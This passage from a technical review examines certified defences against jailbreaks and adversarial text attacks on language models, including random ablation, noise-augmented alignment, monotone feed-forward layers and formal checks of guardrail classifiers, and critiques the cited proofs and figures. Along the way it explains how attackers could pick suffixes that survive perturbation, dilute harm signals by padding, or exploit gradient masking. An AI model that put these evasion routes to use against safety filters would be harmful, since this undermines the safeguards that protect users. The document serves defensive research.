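Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested how changing characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna affects the attacks' success rate. The rate fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero at a particular number. They therefore replaced the k-unstable assumption with a weaker one, under which an attack may still succeed with probability up to ε after at least k characters of the suffix have changed. This multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε.

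In their worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time against GCG on Llama 2, and chooses ε = 5%. A curve fitted to the measured success rates is

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which first falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24. At least 6 of the changed characters are in the suffix with probability 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

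Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies. By the formula, two would be enough. The defence would fail only if both produced harmful answers, so its probability of success would be at least 1 − 0.071² = 99.5%. With ten copies, it would be about 99.998%.

These figures depend on a step that the experiment does not justify. The fitted curve is an average over many suffixes, while the formula requires a limit that holds for each suffix. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work however many characters change, and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate after six changes is 5%, as in the example. But if the suffix is one of the 5%, every copy produces a harmful answer, so adding copies doesn't help. The defence then succeeds about 95% of the time, whether it uses ten copies or a thousand, rather than 99.998%.

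The fitted curve is consistent with this possibility, because it levels off at 1.3% instead of approaching zero. For another kind of character change, it levels off at 4.3%. An attacker could test many suffixes and use only those that withstand such changes, and the defence might never succeed against them.

The threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the defence in this way. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also acknowledge that the curves may not hold for other attacks or models, and tested only models with 7 billion parameters. The certificate is best understood as a forecast for attacks like those measured. Even if its assumptions hold, it gives only a probability of a safe answer, and the defence can still fail on an unlucky set of random changes.

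### Random ablation

Voting can also give a certificate without assuming that attacks are fragile. Random ablation keeps k of a prompt's n tokens at random, deletes or masks the rest, and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict.

Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the tokens to keep, and C(n − r, k) of them use only unchanged tokens. The chance that a sample avoids every changed token is therefore

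ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

For n = 50, k = 10 and r = 2, this is (40 × 39) / (50 × 49) = 0.637.

Suppose each sample keeps tokens at the same positions in the original prompt and the altered one. In 63.7% of cases the remainders are identical, so they get the same verdict. In the worst case, the attacker reverses the verdict in the other 36.3%. If a share p of samples from the original prompt are flagged, at least p − 0.363 of those from the altered prompt are flagged. Most samples from the altered prompt are therefore still flagged if p is above 0.5 + 0.363 = 0.863. In general, p must be above 1.5 − ρ, where ρ is the share of cases with identical remainders.

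| Tokens replaced | Chance that a sample avoids them | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | above 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.637 | above 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.504 | above 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.397 | impossible |

Unlike erase-and-check's guarantee, this certificate covers rewording, but only of two or three words in a 50-token prompt. Keeping fewer tokens would cover more changes, but the classifier would then have to judge a prompt from only a few words.

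The argument applies to both verdicts, so it certifies only that the decision will not change, even if that decision is wrong. If 95% of samples from a harmful prompt pass the filter, the same calculation proves that the prompt will still pass after any two replacements.

A 50-token prompt has more than 10 billion possible remainders of 10 tokens, so a developer has to estimate p by sampling, which makes the certificate probabilistic. If 47 random samples are all flagged, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.863. Certifying three replacements at the same confidence would take about 1,700 samples, all flagged. The deployed filter also has to sample each prompt it receives, which adds a chance that its vote will differ from the exact majority.

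Majority voting works poorly against long additions. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to the 50-token prompt, a sample of 10 tokens avoids all of them only 2.6% of the time, so the samples that contain added tokens can outvote the clean ones. The defender could instead flag the prompt if any sample is flagged. If the base filter flags every clean sample, about 260 samples would catch the attack with 99.9% probability. This rule is a randomised form of erase-and-check, and it also tends to raise false alarms on harmless prompts.

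### Training a model on incomplete prompts

Language models often misjudge prompts with many missing words, which limits how well random ablation works. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fine-tuning a model on safety prompts with randomly hidden tokens. The model learns to judge from the remaining tokens whether a request is harmful. The method never hides the system prompt or the markers that structure the conversation, because an attacker cannot change those.

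On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keeping 70% of the tokens reportedly reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, TAP's from 68.9% to 0.8% and AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to 3.5%, but its accuracy on harmless tasks was only 74.3%.

Cheng and colleagues also report certifying an average of 14.6 changed tokens at this setting, but their proof can't certify even one. It requires the leading verdict's share of the votes to exceed the other's by more than 2(1 − ρ), which for two verdicts is the same as the condition p > 1.5 − ρ above. If the method keeps 70% of the tokens, a sample avoids a single changed token only 30% of the time, so the leading verdict's vote share would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible.

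The printed theorem instead requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ. This condition does not follow from the proof and is too weak. In the 50-token example with two replacements, any vote share above 0.363 would satisfy this condition, even if it is less than a majority.

The reported figure would be too high even under the printed condition. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. Even if every sample agreed, they could conclude only that p was at least 99.993%, so ρ would have to be above 0.000069. When the method keeps 70% of the tokens, ρ is at most 0.3ʳ, which is 0.000066 for r = 8, below that threshold. The certificate could therefore cover at most seven changed tokens.

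The next table compares the reported median number of certified changes with the maximum the proof allows for a prompt of any length. It also gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Tokens kept | Reported median | Most the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

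Under the correct condition, obtaining any certificate greatly reduces accuracy. The method must keep less than half of the prompt to cover even one changed token. When it keeps 10%, it could cover up to six changed tokens, but the model then does little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues say they measured accuracy on harmless tasks with MMLU, but at the 70% setting they report 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another. The claim that the defence barely affects ordinary use therefore needs independent confirmation.

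Another problem is that the proof covers only replaced tokens, although the stated threat model includes insertions and deletions. The method hides tokens without closing the gaps, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. If an attacker inserts a token near the start, every later token moves by one place. Even a sample that hides the inserted token then differs from the original, and the proof no longer applies. The suffix that GCG adds does not move earlier tokens, but it lengthens the prompt, which changes the sampling probabilities.

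Cheng and colleagues call their certificate deterministic, but it depends on sampled votes and a 99.9% confidence level. It also certifies only that the model's choice between refusing and complying stays the same. They count a test prompt as certified only if the model correctly refuses it, so certified accuracy is meant to measure safety on the test set. The faulty condition makes those figures unreliable too. The fall in GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% does not depend on the theorem and may be real, but like a red-teaming result, it is evidence about the attacks they tried.

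## A language model with monotone feed-forward layers

The filters in the previous section mostly change the text a model receives, but it is also possible to change the model's own layers. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, made part of a small language model monotone and found that one kind of attack then succeeded much less often. Their model summarises text instead of screening it, and they claim no certificate. But the model reads ordinary language, which none of the monotone detectors described so far can do.

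### Attention and feed-forward layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates these states with two kinds of layer. An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, so the word "not" can change the state of the word after it. A feed-forward layer then applies the same small network to each token's state separately. Each layer adds its result to the state it received, and normalisation steps rescale the states. The model repeats this pair of layers several times.

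Cooper and colleagues start from the idea that some changes to a text should have predictable effects. More supporting evidence should not weaken a conclusion, and a more severe risk should not make the answer more permissive. In an ordinary transformer, negative weights in the feed-forward layers can cancel such information even if no word in the text signals a reversal. They propose allowing reversals only in attention, which connects words like "not" and "except" to whatever they modify, and limiting the feed-forward layers to preserving or strengthening what attention has established. They compare this design to monotone Boolean circuits, in which negation can occur only at the inputs.

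### The update and its proof

The new feed-forward layer turns a hidden state h into

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah).

Here h is the hidden state, a list of d numbers. Each of the p rows of the matrix A is a semantic direction, such as one along which hidden states move as a text describes a more severe risk. The product Ah gives p coordinates, which measure how far h lies along each direction. The monotone network g takes these coordinates and returns p numbers, which the matrix A⁺ converts back into a change to the hidden state. A⁺ is a right inverse of A, meaning that AA⁺ is the identity matrix, and it exists as long as no row of A is a linear combination of the others.

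One state is above another if none of its coordinates is lower. To prove that F preserves this order, multiply the update by A:

AF(h) = Ah + AA⁺g(Ah) = Ah + g(Ah).

If Ah ≤ Ah′, then g(Ah) ≤ g(Ah′) because g is monotone. Adding the two inequalities gives AF(h) ≤ AF(h′).

For example, suppose the state has two numbers, the only direction is (1, −1), and g is ReLU. The coordinate is then the first number minus the second. The standard right inverse adds half of g's output to the first number and subtracts half from the second.

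| State | Coordinate before | State after | Coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| (5, 1) | 4 | (7, −1) | 8 |

The second state has the higher coordinate both before and after the layer. But raising the first number from 3 to 5 lowered the second number of the result from 0 to −1, so the layer is monotone only in the chosen coordinate, not in the raw numbers.

A developer fixes A before training. Cooper and colleagues suggest taking its rows from existing classifiers or from linear probes trained on pairs of prompts in which one is stronger than the other. They do not report which directions they used in their experiment, or how many. Their definition allows A to be the identity matrix, in which case the directions would just be the individual entries of the hidden state, with no particular meaning.

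### Where the proof stops

Attention and normalisation come between the monotone layers, and neither preserves the order. Suppose a harmful word has a harm coordinate of 4 and receives 90% of a later token's attention, while the other 10% goes to words with a coordinate of 0, so the average is 3.6. If padding with a coordinate of 0 halves the harmful word's share to 45%, the average falls to 1.8. The next feed-forward layer can only preserve the order of the states it receives.

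Normalisation can also reverse the order. A common form divides a state by the root mean square of its numbers. This turns (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45) and (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13), so raising the second input lowers the first output.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the whole transformer is not monotone, but their discussion suggests that worst-case effects must occur at semantic extremes. This is the lowest-corner argument, which holds inside each feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

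The design leaves attention unconstrained so that negations and exceptions can lower a coordinate. An attacker can also write negations and exceptions, so the monotone feed-forward layers alone do not guarantee anything about the effect of added text.

### The experiment

Cooper and colleagues used T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, about 40% of them in the feed-forward layers. They replaced these layers with the new update and fine-tuned the model on about 150,000 summarisation examples. The baseline was an ordinary T5-small fine-tuned on the same data. They also tested the original model without this fine-tuning.

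For summary quality they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary, on 200 news articles. The main attack was HotFlip, which they ran on 100 articles. It computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each input token. The loss is low when the model gives the reference summary a high probability. If a token has the embedding e, replacing it with one whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by roughly

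(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient for that token. The attack picks the five positions with the largest gradients and inserts the tokens that should raise the loss most.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Attacks that succeeded | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 0.42 (21.3%) |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 25.0 | 63% | 0.35 (16.2%) |
| Monotone model | 24.2 | 19% | 0.14 (5.2%) |

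The abstract compares 19% with 69%, but the fine-tuned baseline's 63% is the fairer comparison. The difference is still far too large to be explained by the choice of which 100 articles to attack. The 0.8-point loss in ROUGE-L is small and within the margin of error for 200 articles. The loss was similar on a second news collection, where the score fell from 13.3 to 12.9.

The monotone model did worse in training, though, finishing with a loss of 2.54, against 2.21 for the baseline. If these are the usual averages per token, the monotone model gives the correct next token a probability about 28% lower on average than the baseline does. This makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the conversion as lossless.

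The paper's description of its method also defines a successful attack as one that lowers ROUGE-L by more than 10%, but its results section defines it as one that raises the loss by more than 10%. The reported figures fit the second definition, under which an attack might succeed without noticeably changing the summary.

Measuring the attack's success as a percentage of the original loss also favours a model that starts with a higher loss, and a model that ignored its input would show no change at all. Dividing each average rise by its percentage gives rough losses before the attack of 2.2 for the baseline and 2.7 for the monotone model. After the attack, the losses are about 2.5 and 2.8. The attack raised the monotone model's loss much less, but that model still predicted the reference summaries worse than the baseline did under attack.

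Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results, which they take as a sign of stability. But the attack they describe involves no random choice, and they used the same trained models each time, so the repeats can't show whether a monotone model trained from a different seed would resist the attack equally well. They mention five seeds for all experiments in an appendix, but the tables give results for only one.

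The claim that the experiment isolates monotonicity as the cause of the improvement is also too strong. The new layers differ from the old ones in structure as well as in the signs of their weights, and they replaced pretrained feed-forward layers. A developer could separate these effects by training the same update with weights of any sign, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

### Attacks that add text

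HotFlip replaces tokens, whereas the guarantees for malware and spam filters concern attacks that add content. The experiment's only additive attack used universal triggers, short strings that an attacker puts in front of every input. Cooper and colleagues searched for triggers on 80 articles and tested them on 120 others. The triggers raised the loss by 0.73% for the monotone model, 0.89% for the baseline and 0.97% for the original model. The attack failed against all three models, so it cannot show that one of them is more robust, and Cooper and colleagues consider the effects too small to support strong conclusions.

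The paper's abstract also mentions jailbreaks, but the experiments include none. T5-small has no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, and a higher loss on a summary is very different from a harmful request that passes a filter. The result is a reason to test monotone layers in a harm classifier, but it doesn't show that such a classifier would work.

### Smaller gradients or a sturdier model

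Cooper and colleagues attribute the improvement to the activation functions inside g. If these level off for large inputs, as the sigmoid does, a unit with a very large input has almost no slope and adds almost nothing to the gradient. Because the weights are non-negative, the unit stays in this flat region as the coordinates rise further. HotFlip uses gradients to choose its changes, so it has less guidance. This explanation doesn't apply to activations such as ReLU, whose slope stays at 1 however large the input becomes, and the paper doesn't state which activation g used.

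Even if the explanation is right, the model may really respond less to changes in its input, or there may be harmful changes that the gradient doesn't reveal. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. Suppose one coordinate s has the update s + g(s), where g(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−10s)). At s = 1, g has levelled off and the slope of the whole update is almost exactly 1. An attacker who relies on the slope expects the output to fall by 2 when s is lowered by 2. It actually falls by 3, because g also drops from almost 1 to almost 0. The flat region protects only against increases in s, and replacing a word can also lower s.

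Masking has misled many researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on masking, and developed attacks that get around it. The distilled malware detector described earlier had the same weakness.

There are two standard checks for gradient masking. One is to run attacks that don't use gradients, as *REGroup* (2020) does to show that its own defence isn't masking them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the other, which is to see whether attacks without access to the model's internals succeed where attacks with full access fail. If they do, the defence has probably hidden the gradient instead of removing the weakness.

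Masking may matter less for text than for images. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation made text classifiers only slightly more robust, and suggests this is because the attack uses the gradient only to rank words by importance. HotFlip also uses the gradient to rank, first positions and then replacement tokens. Dividing every gradient by a hundred would leave both rankings unchanged, so uniform shrinkage cannot explain the fall from 63% to 19%. Uneven shrinkage still could, because it might lead the attack to the wrong words.

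Both checks would take little compute on a model this small. The attacker could try a few hundred replacements at each position, measure the true loss for each and keep the one with the highest loss. Alternatively, the attacker could test the monotone model on the altered versions of the 63 articles for which the attack succeeded against the baseline. If most of them also succeeded against the monotone model, gradient masking would be the likely explanation. Cooper and colleagues planned to test whether universal triggers transfer between models but report no results, and they ran no gradient-free version of the word-replacement attack.

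The paper states that its study is limited to T5-small, provides no formal certificates and does not show that monotonicity prevents all attacks. It leaves larger models and stronger theory to future work. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a follow-up.

### A bound on attention

If a developer built a harm classifier this way, with one score that rises with the final harm coordinates, proving that a detection survives would still require a bound on how much attention and normalisation can change those coordinates.

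*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, which would have been the simplest limit. For example, suppose three tokens have the single numbers x, c and −c as their states, and the first token attends to each token in proportion to e raised to the product of their two states. At x = 0 it attends to all three equally, and the slope of its output in x is (1 + 2c²)/3. This slope is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, and it grows without limit as c increases. Bounds exist for states of limited size, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, they grow with the length of the text and the size of the states.

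Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified attention and limited the weights during training so that the whole model had a known Lipschitz bound. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a detection one point above the threshold is guaranteed to survive only changes smaller than 10⁻²⁶⁴. The true sensitivity is probably far lower, since the numbers inside the model stayed small in practice, but a proof has to use the bound.

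A verifier can instead calculate bounds for one stated set of inputs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says this is difficult for attention because of softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, and products of quantities that both vary. The softmax step alone can be solved exactly if each score lies in its own interval. Raising one token's score always moves the weighted average towards that token's value, so the average is lowest when each score is at one end of its interval. With values of 4 and 0 and scores between 0 and 1, the lowest average is 1.08, when the first token scores 0 and the second scores 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses this property to optimise softmax exactly, without first replacing it with looser bounds.

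Errors from the other operations still accumulate. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) tested CROWN, a bound-propagation method, and a semidefinite method on single units. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per unit, and the semidefinite method took a median of 10 to 22 seconds. CROWN's bounds were loose by 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of the errors from individual operations. With softmax counted as one operation, most of that sum came from the feed-forward activation and from multiplying attention weights by values.

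Monotone layers would help with the feed-forward part, since two runs of g, at the lowest and highest corners, give the exact range of each coordinate in Ah. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) extends this to a network that subtracts one monotone network from another, so it can also represent decreasing functions. The lower limit is the first network's output at the lowest corner minus the second's at the highest. These limits need not be exact. For a function whose true range is [0, 1], one split into two monotone parts gives [−2, 2] and another gives [−1, 1]. Training can favour the tighter split, and on small regression and control problems the resulting ranges were 5.1% wider than those of a much slower verifier. But these methods do not bound attention, which takes the whole hidden state as input and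 not just the coordinates in Ah.

Padding is even harder to defend against, because the attacker chooses how many tokens to add. If a harmful token has an attention score of 0 and the attacker adds 100 tokens that score 1, the harmful token gets less than 0.4% of the attention. The designer would have to limit the share that added words can take, or replace the average with a maximum, as in the malware detectors. A maximum would protect the harm coordinate from dilution, but it would also prevent attention from lowering that coordinate when the text contains a real negation.

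### Directions that track harm

Even a complete proof about Ah would be useless if a harmful request could have low coordinates. Linear probes are the obvious source of directions, but their results vary widely. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe on a small Gemma model that scored 99.6% on prompts like those in its training data but only 29.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Such a probe may have learned typical wording instead of harm. Probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) did better than a baseline based on words alone, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

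A direction may also track the wrong property. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a model's representation of harm from its representation of whether to refuse. A probe trained on the prompts a model refuses might yield a direction for refusal instead of harm, which would miss the harmful requests that the model accepts.

The direction can also differ from layer to layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learned a separate direction for each layer of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm signal for harmful prompts was almost absent in roughly the first eight layers, then rose steadily through the middle layers. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the direction for self-harm changed substantially between early and late layers, so a single fixed A would fit some layers badly.

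If each layer uses a different A, the proofs for the individual layers can't be combined, even without attention. For example, one layer might measure harm along (1, 0) and the next along (0.8, 0.6), about 37° away.

| State | Harm in the first layer's direction | Harm in the next layer's direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The second state is more harmful by the first layer's measure but less harmful by the next layer's, so each layer could be monotone in its own direction without the two together being monotone.

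Further training can also rotate the direction, by up to 35° between a base model and its successors in the transfer study. The old probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, which is encouraging for a classifier that fixes A in advance. But a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, so a developer would have to recalibrate it on their own data.

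## A formal check of guardrail classifiers

A proof about a classifier can avoid the problem of bounding attention by starting after the last attention layer. Kezins and colleagues do this for guardrail classifiers, which screen inputs to protect language models. They collect a classifier's internal representations of harmful prompts, draw a region around them and check whether the classifier's final step flags every point in the region. All three classifiers they trained failed the check. Their mathematics is sound, but ordinary testing would have found most of what the failures show.

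### Why they check only the last layer

Local guarantees suit images, because changing an image's pixels slightly normally doesn't change what it shows. Words have no in-between values, and replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Kezins and colleagues consider it an open problem to define a neighbourhood of a text that is both meaningful and easy to compute with. Using text embeddings does not solve this by itself. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a ball around a sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence. A proof for the whole ball would then cover only one text.

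Their other reason is that bounds become too loose as they pass through a deep transformer. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both vary, and verifiers replace each product with a linear bound. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09 but the bound is 0.9. A transformer computes a huge number of such products, and the errors accumulate. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* estimates that verifiers that treat one operation at a time overstate the nonlinear part of a GPT-2 block's response to a small change in one token by a median factor of 140. That estimate is for a single block, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12.

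### A box around harmful prompts

The transformer turns a prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden state of one token that summarises the whole prompt. The last layer, called the head, turns this list x into a score:

f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Kezins and colleagues run known harmful prompts through the transformer and draw a box around the resulting hidden states. Before drawing the box, they rotate the axes to follow the main directions in which the hidden states vary, which makes the box fit more tightly. They apply the same rotation to the weights, so every score is unchanged and the proof remains exact.

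Suppose the box extends from lᵢ to uᵢ along axis i. The lowest value of z = w·x + b in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

This is the lowest-corner argument, except that the lowest-scoring corner takes the upper end of each axis with a negative weight. Because σ increases with z, σ(z_min) is the lowest score in the box. If σ(z_min) exceeds the threshold τ, the head flags every point in the box.

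For example, let the weights be (2, −1), the bias 1.5 and the threshold 0.6, with both sides of the box running from 0 to 1. The worst corner is (0, 1), where z = 0.5 and the score is 0.62, so the box gets a certificate. Now add one harmful prompt at (1, 2), which stretches the second side to 2. The worst corner becomes (0, 2), where z = −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so the box loses its certificate. The new prompt scores 0.82, well above the threshold, but the box fails because of a corner that may not correspond to any prompt.

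Empty corners are a much bigger problem when there are many axes. Suppose z averages 10, and each of 768 axes independently adds a uniformly random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. The standard deviation of z is only 1.6, so even the lowest of 10,000 prompts would probably score above 0.9. At the worst corner, every axis adds −0.1, so z is −66.8 and the score is practically zero.

Kezins and colleagues also tried dividing the harmful prompts into dense clusters and drawing a separate box around each.

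### The Gaussian-mixture version

A box gives an empty corner as much importance as the crowded middle. As an alternative, Kezins and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the hidden states as K overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Cloud c contains a share π_c of the points and has centre μ_c and covariance Σ_c, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Within a cloud, z has a normal distribution with mean w·μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The probability that the head flags a point drawn from the mixture is therefore

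P = Σ π_c · [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − (w·μ_c + b)) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))],

summed over the clouds. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the value of z at which the score equals the threshold.

This calculation uses the weights from the example and a single cloud centred on (0.5, 0.5), whose coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.12. It has to exceed 0.41, so P is 92%. If the coordinates have a correlation of −0.8, the standard deviation of z rises to 1.43 and P falls to 87%.

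Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of their three models. Its hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a full covariance matrix has more than 8 million separate entries, too many to estimate from 10,000 prompts.

They call P a probabilistic certificate, but it is an estimate of the detection rate for prompts that resemble the collected ones. Attackers can search the mixture for prompts that the head passes, or search outside it, rather than drawing prompts from it at random.

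### Results for three classifiers

Kezins and colleagues built classifiers from BERT and GPT-2, two small and fairly old language models, and from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained all three on AEGIS 2.0, a guardrail dataset. They derived the harmful region from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech that is often implicit.

They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless records to set two thresholds for each classifier. The best threshold gives the best balance between misses and false alarms, while the cautious threshold is low enough that the classifier misses none of the 100 harmful records. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

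No box received a certificate for any model at either threshold, whether the model used one box or several. The table gives the mixture results along with the error counts implied by the reported accuracy and detection rates.

| Classifier and threshold | Harmful records missed (of 100) | Harmless records flagged (of 100) | Mixture probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best (0.48) | 14 | 6 | 55% |
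| BERT, cautious (0.13) | 0 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, best (0.37) | 15 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, cautious (0.15) | 0 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 0 | 3 | 80% |

BERT reaches 100% only at a threshold that flags most harmless records, and GPT-2 reaches 98% with even more false alarms. The mixture probabilities also fit poorly with the error counts. GPT-2 made 40 errors at its best threshold and Llama made 3, yet the mixture gives GPT-2 the higher probability. For BERT, the mixture implies that the classifier misses 45% of harmful prompts, but it missed only 14 of the 100 in the test. Either the mixture describes the hidden states badly or the test records were much easier than the rest. Counting how many of the 10,000 harmful records each classifier flags would show which, and would measure the detection rate to within about one percentage point without a mixture.

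### How well the regions capture harm

A certificate for a region is useful only if new harmful prompts fall inside it. Kezins and colleagues built the regions from 9,900 harmful records, then checked how many of the remaining 100 harmful records and 100 harmless ones fell inside. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the new harmful records. Using several boxes raised this to 28% at most.

They explain the result by saying that Llama spreads its representations of harm widely. The number of axes also explains much of it. A new record from the same source as the 9,900 has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside their range on a given axis, and it must be within range on all 4,096 axes to be inside the box. If the axes were independent, the probability of that would be only 44%, even for a perfectly representative sample. With 768 axes, as in the smallest GPT-2, it would be 86%, close to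 the 83% that GPT-2's box actually contained.

GPT-2's box had the opposite problem. Its precision was only 56%, which by the usual definition means that about 65 of the 100 harmless records were also inside it. (Kezins and colleagues describe precision as the share of harmless records left outside, which would put 44 inside.) A classifier certified for this box would have to flag every harmless record inside it.

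The mixtures were more flexible. A record counted as inside if its density was above the fifth percentile. By this rule, Llama's mixture captured up to 97% of new harmful records when it did not model correlations.

### What the failed boxes show

Among the 10,000 harmful records, the lowest score was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below even the cautious thresholds. Each model's single box contains all of these records, so it had to fail. For BERT and GPT-2 at their best thresholds, the miss rates of about 15% already made failure almost certain. When there are several boxes, the clustering method can leave stray records outside them, possibly including the worst-scoring ones. Kezins and colleagues give only one verdict for each set of boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed.

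They anticipate the objection that the boxes failed only because they were drawn too loosely, and reply that the low-scoring records are real misses. That is true, but they found these misses by running the classifiers, without needing the proof. If they had used the tightest convex region around the records instead of a box, the proof would have been equivalent to running the classifier on every record, because the head is linear up to the sigmoid and its lowest score over such a region always occurs at one of the records. A box adds empty space, which makes the test stricter but not clearly more relevant.

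A failing corner is also of little use to a developer. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn it back into text, so it can't serve as a new training example the way a verifier's counterexamples did for the spam-account classifiers.

The sigmoid is the only monotone part of these classifiers, and it is common to all classifiers with this kind of head. The score rises with z, the sigmoid's input, but adding words to a prompt can raise or lower z. The method therefore does not protect against someone padding a harmful prompt to lower its score, and it would not make a classifier more monotone.

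Even a successful certificate would cover a set of hidden states, not the texts an attacker can write. Rewording a harmful prompt may move its hidden state outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. Even without an attack, most new harmful records were outside Llama's box. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch between regions and texts the embedding gap, and proposes measuring it by automatically generating rewordings of the sentences in a verified region. Kezins and colleagues tested their regions on new records but not on rewordings of the old ones.

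They acknowledge most of these limits, including that the method certifies nothing about kinds of harm missing from the records, such as chemical weapons or self-harm, and that it leaves the transformer itself unchecked. Collecting more examples could address the first limit, but they regard a proof for the whole classifier as an open problem. They trained their own classifiers, so their results don't show whether deployed systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers would fail.

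### What a proof about texts needs

Let E be the transformer without its head, and let A(P) be the set of texts that an attacker can make from a harmful prompt P. A guarantee for texts needs two statements about some region R:

- E(P′) is in R for every P′ in A(P).
- f(x) > τ for every x in R.

Together, the statements about E and f prove that the classifier flags everything the attacker can make from P. Kezins and colleagues show how to check the statement about f, which is easy for a linear head. A proof of the statement about E is missing, and it requires a bound on where the transformer maps every allowed change of a harmful prompt.

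If A(P) is a short list, a developer can run the transformer on every text in it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this for text embeddings. It takes a declared list of edits that preserve the meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and finds the largest distance r that any of them moves the embedding. It also measures how far the embedding moves under edits that change the meaning, since a constant embedding would be stable but useless. If the same method were applied to a guardrail classifier, z could fall by at most r times the length of the vector w. In the two-dimensional example, a prompt with z = 1.5 would stay flagged if no edit moved its embedding by more than 0.48. A short list doesn't require this limit, however, because the developer can run the whole classifier on each text and see whether it is flagged.

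Lists quickly become too long to check every entry. *S-GBT* (2026) states the usual goal for defenses against synonym attacks, that the label must stay the same whichever words the attacker replaces with synonyms. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, there are more than 10¹⁹ versions. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* shows how to compute the exact worst case over such lists efficiently for a single attention head, but leaves certification through many layers to future work.

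### Proofs for whole text classifiers

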